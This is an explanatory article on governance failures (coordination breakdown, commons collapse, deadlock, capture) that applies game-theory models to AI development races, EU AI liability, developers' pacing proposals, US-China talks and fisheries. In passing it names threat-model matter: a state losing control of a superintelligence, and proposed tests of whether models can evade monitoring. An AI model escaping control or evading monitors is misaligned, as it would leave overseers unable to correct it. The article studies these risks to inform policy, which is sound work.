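# Failures of Agreement and Capture in Governance: Coordination Breakdown, Fragmented Vetoes, Commons Collapse and Control by One Actor

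## What are the two families of governance failure?

Governance is making rules for a group and getting the group to keep them. Parliaments, treaty conferences, regulators, standards bodies and villages that share a pasture all do it. A governance failure occurs when a rule-making process produces a worse outcome for the people it serves than another that was available. Some failures come from ignorance or incompetence. Those that come from conflicting interests usually belong to one of two families. In a failure of agreement, many actors do not agree on a limit or a change, and they all live with the result. In capture, one actor or group deliberately and repeatedly steers the process away from the public interest and toward its own.

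The two families of failure can look identical from outside. In a hypothetical case, a draft rule would require AI developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, but two years after the draft appears, the rule still hasn't been adopted.

Suppose ten governments negotiated the draft under a procedure that required all ten signatures. All ten preferred the draft to having no rule, but one wanted the testing laboratory on its own soil, another wanted a five-year delay for its domestic companies, and the rest held back their signatures to see what those two would get. Each expected another government to give way, and the conference ran out of time before they agreed.

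In another case, all ten governments were ready to sign, but one large developer did not want to pay for the tests. It had supplied most of the conference's technical staff and had hinted at a future job for the official who set the agenda. The week before the vote, the official withdrew the draft for "further study", the fourth draft to be withdrawn that way.

Both cases ended with a draft, a delay and no rule, so they would look the same to a newspaper reader. But none of the ten squabbling governments wanted that result, while the developer wanted it and worked for it. The remedies differ too. Lowering the threshold to eight signatures might well have let the draft pass despite the hold-outs, but it would not have stopped the developer, because that case never came to a vote.

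### Five terms

The *status quo* is the policy that stands if nobody makes a decision. In both versions of the story, that means no compulsory testing. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo, so each of the ten governments is a veto player.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that helps someone and harms no one, such as two nurses swapping shifts because each prefers the other's hours. In *The anatomy of government failure*, Keech and Munger (2015) proposed that a government has failed if it did not choose an available Pareto improvement, or chose one but did not carry it out. They proposed this test to replace the usual one, which is whether a government corrected the defects of a market.

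Their test fits the ten hold-outs exactly, since all ten would have gained from the draft. It fits capture less well, because the developer loses money if the rule passes. Passing the rule is therefore not a Pareto improvement, even if the public gains a hundred times what the developer loses. The public could pay the developer to stop objecting, and then nobody would lose, but few people would call that a remedy. This is why the definition of governance failure given above uses the phrase "worse for the people it serves", which covers both families but requires someone to judge whom the process serves and weigh their gains against other people's losses.

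People sometimes hold out against a change that would benefit everyone, partly because there is often more than one such change. Munger points out in The Daily Economy's *Government Failure in One Lesson* that two alternatives may both be Pareto improvements on the status quo and still favour different people. Suppose a treaty would set up a laboratory, and every party would be better off with the treaty than without it, whichever country hosted the laboratory. The parties would agree that they should have a treaty but could still fight over where to put the laboratory.

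An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account. The textbook example is factory smoke that soils the neighbours' washing. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this example in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, and extended it to politics. They argued that a tax a person pays unwillingly for services in someone else's district is an external cost to that person, just as the soot is to the neighbours. Collective decisions can therefore impose externalities as well as remove them.

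An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium where everybody does it, because no driver gains by switching sides alone. An equilibrium need not be good. Suppose two developers both skip safety tests, and each would lose customers to the other if it alone spent six months testing. Both might prefer that both tested, but neither changes its choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. That description fits failures of agreement but not capture, where one actor intends the outcome.

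### Sorting failures by who may act

A practical way to separate the families is to ask whose approval is enough for something to happen. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a citizen choosing among decision rules, from "any one person may act for the group" to "everyone must agree", and compared the costs the citizen could expect under each.

Where anyone may act alone, the danger is overuse or racing. Their example is a town that pays for all public services with a property tax, which adjusts automatically to cover whatever the town spends. Any resident may order street repairs. A resident who does so gets a smooth road outside the house and pays only a small share of the bill, because the tax spreads it over the whole town. Everyone reasons the same way, so the town ends up with too much roadwork and too little of everything else. When the shared resource can wear out, as a fishery can, this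 logic leads to *commons collapse*, in which users who cannot shut one another out run the resource down until it yields little or nothing. When the actors would all gain from moving together but each defects or doubts the rest, the result is *coordination breakdown*, as with the two developers who skip their tests.

This kind of failure can happen even when nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group whose members all care only about the common good. Each member can launch an initiative alone, estimates its value with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one of N members launches it is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors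 with a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision-maker launches it about 16% of the time, and a group of four about 50% of the time. The risk grows with group size because the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the highest estimate tends to be higher in a larger group. The model assumes that members' errors are independent and that they do not confer, so it exaggerates the risk for groups that talk.

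Where everyone must consent, the danger is *deadlock*, in which the status quo stands even though a change could benefit every veto holder. Buchanan and Tullock explained that this happens because, under unanimity, each voter has a monopoly on their own consent, which the others need, and can try to extract the whole benefit of the deal in exchange for it. If only some of the group must agree, the others can replace a member who asks for too much. As the rule approaches unanimity, fewer replacements are available, so members have more to gain by holding out.

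Property can become unusable in the same way. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) asked why so many Moscow storefronts stood empty after Soviet rule ended, while the kiosks outside were full of goods. He concluded that several parties each had the right to keep others out of a storefront, so none could use it effectively. He called such a resource an anticommons, the mirror image of a commons.

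The symmetry is mathematically exact in at least one simple case. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, imagined a vacant lot next to a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. The value of a space in the nearby lot falls in a straight line as the lot fills, and is a − bQ when Q cars are parked there. A single owner who charges the most profitable price fills the lot to half the level at which crowding would wipe out its advantage, and collects a²/(4b). If n people can each run cars into the lot independently, and none can exclude the others, total value drops to na²/(b(n + 1)²). Total value drops to the same amount if n people each issue a permit in a different colour and every driver must hold all the colours, because each issuer sets a price without regard to the business the others lose. With two people in either role, the lot yields 89% of what the single owner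 got from it. With ten it yields 33%, and the lot is jammed in the first arrangement and nearly empty in the second. Buchanan and Yoon note that the exact match depends on the straight-line decline in value. Even without it, both arrangements lose value for the same reason, which is that each person ignores the losses they impose on the others.

In this model, total value is highest under a single owner, which is a reason to hesitate before treating control by one actor as a failure in itself. However, the model measures only the total, and the owner keeps all of it.

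A process in which one named actor decides is at risk of capture, but it is not necessarily captured. A town may appoint a commissioner to decide on all road repairs, which Buchanan and Tullock thought would cost the average taxpayer less than letting every resident order them. Tsebelis counted only one veto player in Westminster-style governments, and few people would call all of those captured. Capture begins when one interest arranges for decisions to repeatedly serve it at the expense of the people the process exists for. The captor may hold the power to decide or, like the developer in the invented example, may work through the official who does. It is often a *dominant actor*, meaning a firm, state, project or tightly organised group that can settle an outcome without the consent of the others.

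The word "unilateral" blurs these distinctions because it can describe action by any member of a group, a veto, or rule by one person. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to any member of a group who can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others think. Their examples include one country out of twenty that decides to cool the planet with sulphate aerosols and a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council that vetoes a resolution. In ordinary speech, people also use the word when a dictator or a dominant company imposes its will. Buchanan and Tullock insisted on separating a rule that lets *any* person act from one that lets a single *identified* person act, and remarked that writers often overlook the difference.

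The distinction matters because it affects whether restraining the culprit solves the problem. If someone talks the aerosol-spraying country out of its plan, nineteen others still have the technology, and any of them may misjudge whether to use it next year. Restraining a dominant actor may well end the problem, since no one else was in a position to do the same.

| Failure | Who holds power | What each actor wants | What goes wrong | Who gains |
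|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination breakdown | Each actor, over its own conduct only | Joint restraint, without being the only one to hold back | Actors race or defect | A defector at first; nobody once all defect |
| Commons collapse | Many users, none able to exclude the rest | A larger share of the resource | The resource runs down | Early and heavy users, until it gives out |
| Deadlock | Every holder of a veto | The change, on better terms | The status quo stands | Often nobody; sometimes a holder who liked the status quo |
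| Capture | One interest, directly or through the official who decides | The captor wants favourable rules; the others want the process to serve them | Decisions repeatedly favour the captor | The captor |

Losses from deadlock are the hardest to see. Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in *The Wealth of the Commons*, gives the example of dozens of patent owners who block a promising line of drug research. An empty fishing ground is visible, but nobody advertises the cures they gave up on.

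### Mixed cases

The four rows are ideal types, simplified descriptions to compare with real cases. Real cases mix the types, sometimes heavily, as the European Union's abandoned AI Liability Directive shows.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the directive in September 2022. According to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, the directive would have helped people harmed by AI systems to sue. Courts could have presumed that the system caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The directive needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, to become law. In February 2025 the Commission listed it among its planned withdrawals.

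The European Commission officially attributed its decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive to deadlock. *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the annex that lists the proposals to be withdrawn, gives the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". Kroet (2025), in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*, reported Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič's explanation that the proposals on the list were sometimes stuck for many years. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, instead attributed the decision to "pressure from industry lobbyists" and accused the Commission of giving in to large technology firms.

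Neither account holds up well alone. The European Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason for 22 of the 37 withdrawals, which makes it close to a stock phrase. For several of those, including an equal-treatment directive from 2008, it added that the proposal was "blocked", but it did not say this about AI liability. Nobody had put the AI liability proposal to a vote, either. Lawmakers had suspended work on it until the EU finished its main AI law, Voss had only begun consulting industry that month, and the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled a plenary vote for February 2026.

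But Voss offered lobbying as the likely answer without evidence of who had lobbied whom. Even one successful lobbying campaign would not amount to capture, which requires a pattern. There was also real disagreement about the directive that could have arisen without lobbying. The Parliament's own internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), accepted that American criticism of EU rules may have influenced the Commission, but also pointed to loopholes in the draft and the long-standing difficulty of getting European countries to agree on the law of damages.

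If the internal market committee was right, the EU lost nothing by dropping the directive, and there was no governance failure to explain. If it was wrong, the failure most likely had two causes: agreement would have been hard to reach, and the Commission, under pressure from an industry that welcomed the withdrawal, had the power to stop trying. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025, and that December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted by a large majority not to challenge the decision. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that the centre-right firmly opposed a challenge and that progressive members let the matter go to avoid damaging their case in a different lawsuit.

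## Why do actors who would all gain from restraint fail to agree on it?

In a coordination breakdown, every actor would gain if all of them held back, but they still don't. The EU's AI Liability Directive is a different case, because nobody established that the EU would have been better off with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists coordination failures among the conditions that make every AI risk worse, since they can prevent collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem. But people use "coordination failure" for several different situations, and a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

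### Three games

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to restrain themselves, by testing every model for six months before release, or to race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that restrains while the other races gets 0, because it loses its customers. Whether a promise of mutual restraint would hold depends on the payoff from racing while the other restrains, which is not yet specified.

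If that number is 5, the developers are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does (5 against 4 if the other restrains, 2 against 0 if it races), so both race and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. Better information doesn't help, because a developer that knew its rival was restraining would still race. A fine of more than 2 points for racing would help, because it makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 1.5 is too small for that, but it cuts the payoff from racing alone to 3.5, so a developer that trusts its rival to restrain will now keep its word.

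If a developer that races alone gets only 3 from the start, the game is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer wants to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and doubt about what the other will do can by itself keep the developers in the second, which is worse for both. The remedy is verification, through inspections, shared test records or anything else that lets each developer see what the other is doing. The payoffs don't have to change, because neither developer wants to race while the other restrains.

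Developers that trust each other completely may still fail to agree because they want different terms, like the treaty parties who all want a laboratory but disagree about where to put it. One kind of limit might be worth 4.5 to the first developer and 3.5 to the second, and another kind the reverse. Both developers prefer either limit to racing, but each holds out for its favourite. Inspections and fines would not help, because nobody is hiding anything or breaking an agreement. The developers need a way to divide the gains, such as a compromise limit worth 4 to each, a payment from the one that gets its way, or a coin toss.

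### How much trust restraint requires

In the stag hunt, let p be the chance that all the others show restraint. Restraint then earns 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 4p. Racing earns 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is rational only if 4p is at least p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3.

With several rivals, a single racer spoils the result for everyone who held back, so a developer needs all of its rivals to show restraint. Suppose it has 90% trust in each rival and the rivals decide independently. The chance that three rivals all hold back is 0.9³, or 0.73, which passes the test. With four, the chance drops to 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which just fails it, so the developer races even though nobody has become greedier or less honest. With nine rivals, it would need about 96% trust in each. The economist Mancur Olson also made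 group size central to his account of collective action.

These figures assume that the rivals decide independently. If all four base their decisions on the same law or the same inspector's report, they will tend to all restrain or all race, and the chance that all of them restrain may be close to 90%. One public check that everybody believes can therefore do more good than many private assurances.

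The same multiplication causes trouble even among well-meaning actors who can each act alone, a problem Bostrom and colleagues modelled as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the same dangerous model. All want to publish only safe models, but each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this one as safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Verification would only detect the release after it happened, and there are no gains to divide because the laboratories already want the same thing.

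Comparing judgments before any laboratory acts would help. If the laboratories can't confer, each can demand a stronger case for publishing than it would if it were the only one deciding. To make ten laboratories together as safe as one, each would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.5%. Bostrom and colleagues defended this kind of deference to the group as a "principle of conformity". But laboratories that cautious will also withhold some models that were safe.

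### The first model of an AI race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) with the first formal model of a race to build superintelligence at the expense of safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which sets its chance of avoiding a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner causes a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0.

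In the simplest version of the model, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's safety level s is the probability that it avoids disaster, and a team gets 1 for a safe win and nothing if another team wins. Suppose first that every team knows the others' capabilities. The runner-up will cut its safety level almost to zero, because a tiny chance of winning safely is worth more to it than a certain loss. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead. If it is 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

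With two teams, the average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is 67%. With five teams, the average lead shrinks to 1/6 and the average risk rises to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that extra teams can make a race more dangerous. In this version, the risk rises because the leader's nearest rival is closer, on average, in a larger field.

Their other result was that, surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, none can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up. In the simple version, two teams then settle on a safety level of 1/2, for a risk of 50% instead of 67%. With five teams, the risk is 80% instead of 83%.

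These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. One assumption, that a disaster leaves a team no worse off than losing the race, is hard to accept. Under it, a team will take almost any risk of human extinction to come first.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from two premises held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argued that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the state building the system lost control of it, that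 state would face something stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma".

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for cooperating alone. A state that expects the other to cooperate with probability p should then cooperate if 10p is at least 2p + (1 − p), which holds when p is at least 1/9. They therefore thought that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But the low threshold depends on invented payoffs. In the developers' stag hunt the threshold was 2/3, because mutual restraint was only twice as good as mutual racing, rather than ten times as good.

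In another of their examples, a state would race anyway. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers domination by the rival as bad as extinction, it will build the superintelligence. To change its decision, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of the rival building one from 20% to below 10%.

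The prospect of a terrible disaster can encourage restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that any race, whether one side runs it or both, adds D to the expected loss of each of the two developers in the stag hunt. The trust each needs in the other's restraint falls from 2/3 to 2/(3 + D), so a D of 15 brings it down to 1/9, but it never reaches zero. A developer that is certain its rival will race expects to lose D whatever it does, so D doesn't affect its decision and it races too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players may race however large the catastrophe.

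The disagreement comes down to whether one side's caution reduces the danger while the other keeps racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a cautious state with a large lead may still finish first. They assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and find four possible outcomes, depending on how costly a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two states are:

- If the cost is high enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other.
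- If the cost is too low, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Between these, there is a zone where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause.
- In the fourth case the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

The two superpowers could therefore move from one game to another without either changing its values, simply because the gap between them narrowed.

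Others think the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that defection always pays in AI development and that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons, partly because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But a drone helps the side that flies it and doesn't expose that side to a shared catastrophe, so the war can't show how states would behave if racing endangered them too.

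Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. They think advocates of racing may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The calculations above treat p as a fact about the rival, but if racing does have this effect, p depends partly on what the state itself does.

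### Seeing the rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. The question helps distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which an honest player would answer no, from a game in which each player would pause if the others did. Amodei's answer is less informative, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Neither man risked anything by answering, so both answers are limited evidence of what they would do.

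Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Early on, the extra profit outweighs the risk, so each firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational. Then neither goes past the point where the extra profit would no longer be worth the risk to a firm racing alone. Either can safely stop there, because the other will see it and have no reason to continue.

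If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm thinks it quite likely that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

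Within a middle range of speeds, faster detection can make restraint less likely. A firm that will learn quickly that its rival has stopped can safely wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Even faster detection solves the problem, because a firm that stops first can then count on its rival to follow almost immediately.

A second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the top speed of AI development, and disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of it. When both firms race, their profits grow at rate G. If AI starts level with safety research, the firms are better off keeping pace with it than racing only if the effective disaster rate from racing is at least (1 − g)G. For example,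 if safety research moves at half of top speed and racing raises profits by 20% a year, the disaster rate must be at least 10% a year.

The threshold is so high because the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. At a disaster rate of 5% a year, both firms would rather race, which is rational for them even though the public might be far worse off. Neither trust nor verification would help, because the firms have no shared interest in restraint. The harm to everyone else is an externality, and only making the firms bear it, such as through liability or a fine, would change their choice. At higher disaster rates, racing and pacing can both be equilibria, and at the highest rates only pacing is.

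The paper also finds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the two results concern different kinds of information. In the 2016 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to what they do, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models also see whether a rival has slowed down and can respond.

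Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much about its strength that it threatens the state's security, and this is difficult in practice. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on whom Katzke and Futerman draw, regard this as the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that the development of superintelligence could be monitored, because it would require enormous data centres, which other states can already observe. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the training over many sites or to train with far less computing power.

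### Can competition raise standards?

In all these models, competition works against safety. Amodei argues that it can also promote safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

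Job candidates are changing the payoffs in these games. If engineers prefer to work for companies that publish safety tests, a company gains by publishing them even when its rivals don't. This can only work for practices that outsiders can see, and only when the talent or customers they attract are worth more than what the company gives up. A company that delays a model by half a year may well lose more than it gains this way.

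The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the overall strategy. Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate, and adds that a company could lead on standards from second place. That objection is hard to answer without knowing how quickly Anthropic's influence would fade if it fell behind.

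### The developers' proposals

In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon said he agreed. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

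OpenAI's stated reasons for wanting common limits fit a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to cooperate if the others do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep developing without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. It said it had paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to accept limits, so these statements don't establish which game the companies are in. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play, and without those provisions it would fail if a company still did best by racing while the others held back.

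To set limits, the developers need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested *perplexity* a week earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better for both.

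Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss describes a model after the first stage of its training, so it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

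OpenAI's own models illustrate the objection. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives these figures, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

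A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on the first stage would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

A limit that developers can partly work around might still slow AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and there is good reason for doubt, because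 laboratories under a cap would put far more effort into improving whatever the cap didn't restrict.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree partly on technical grounds and partly over the terms of restraint. A cap on loss would constrain a developer most if its strength is the first stage of training, and least if it excels at reinforcement learning, so the choice of measure also determines who slows down most. Nothing published shows that either company chose its position for that reason, and the figures support Kaplan's objection whatever his motives. According to IT之家, Kaplan instead proposes a package that includes capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

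The auditors may matter most, because at present nobody outside a laboratory can check its claims. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its internal code and that third parties can't verify them, and Pachocki himself acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The same problem affects Anthropic's promises. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company had also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

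So the developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt with an added dispute over terms, but they lack the verification that a stag hunt requires. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A law with penalties would work even if the game were a prisoner's dilemma, and it would avoid some of the antitrust trouble that competitors risk by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

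### The talks between the United States and China

No legislature can bind both the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader and vaguer commitment.

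Which game this resembles depends on the decision. Each country has its own reasons to keep a human in charge of launching nuclear weapons, whatever the other does, so promising to do so gives up little and requires little trust. Defence against drone swarms is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that waits for a human to approve each shot may lose to the side that doesn't. The reported agreement covers both without distinguishing them. It also leaves unclear whether "involved" means approving each strike or only setting the rules in advance, and without a text, inspectors would have no standard to check against. A spoken assurance may raise trust slightly, which helps somewhat in a stag hunt but very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

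China may be less intent on racing to build the most capable AI than many Americans imagine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. If this is right, American policy rests on too low an estimate of p, and acting on that estimate could make it come true.

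ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions a different payoff, the 0 for restraining while the other side races. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. Restrictions on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

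Small changes to that payoff greatly affect how much trust is required. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, the trust required falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is worth 2, no trust is required, and the United States could slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's argument is strongest for delayed releases, but these would not slow the race itself, because American companies could still build more capable models in private. The argument is weaker for limits on development, because the United States would give up some of its lead and would need to know how much of China's progress depends on following it.

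## Why do shared resources collapse, and when do they last?

AI developers who race harm one another directly, by taking customers or risking a shared disaster, while people who share a fishing ground do so indirectly, by depleting the stock they all depend on. Every catch leaves fewer fish to breed, so overfishing this year lowers everyone's catch in later years. Economists call a fishing ground a *common-pool resource* because it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

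### From Lloyd's cattle to Hardin's tragedy

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, described the problem in an 1833 lecture. EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd* quotes a passage in which he pointed out that when a man puts more cattle into his own field, they eat grass that would have fed the animals he already has. On a common, the extra cattle also eat grass that would have fed his neighbours' animals, so he bears only part of the loss.

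The American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the argument famous in *Tragedy of the Commons*, which describes a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. If there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage, spread evenly, the owner bears 1.5 of the damage and comes out 8.5 ahead. But if all ten add a cow, each gains 10 and loses 15. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

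The arithmetic shows that the herdsmen will overuse the pasture, meaning they will keep more cattle than is best for the group. It doesn't show that they will keep adding cattle until the grass is gone, because nobody pays for a cow that will starve. Herdsmen can overuse a pasture for generations without it collapsing.

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon had already worked out where overuse stops. In 1951 he surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, where the number of lobster traps and fishermen had grown substantially but the catch had not risen for years. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation reflected the fact that the sea yielded no *rent*, meaning income beyond the cost of boats and labour. According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony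 Scott, rather than Hardin, with the first modern statement of the problem.

### A fishery in numbers

The Gordon-Schaefer model combines Gordon's economics with the biologist Milner Schaefer's account of fish populations. Li, Liu and Tu (2026) treat it as the foundation of the field in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*. In this example, X is the stock of fish in thousands of tonnes, and E is the fishing effort in boats. Each year the stock grows by 0.4X(1 − X/100), and the boats catch 0.01EX. A thousand tonnes of fish sells for 10, and running a boat for a year costs 2.

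Left alone, the stock rises to 100, the most the water can support. It grows fastest at 50, when it adds 10 a year.

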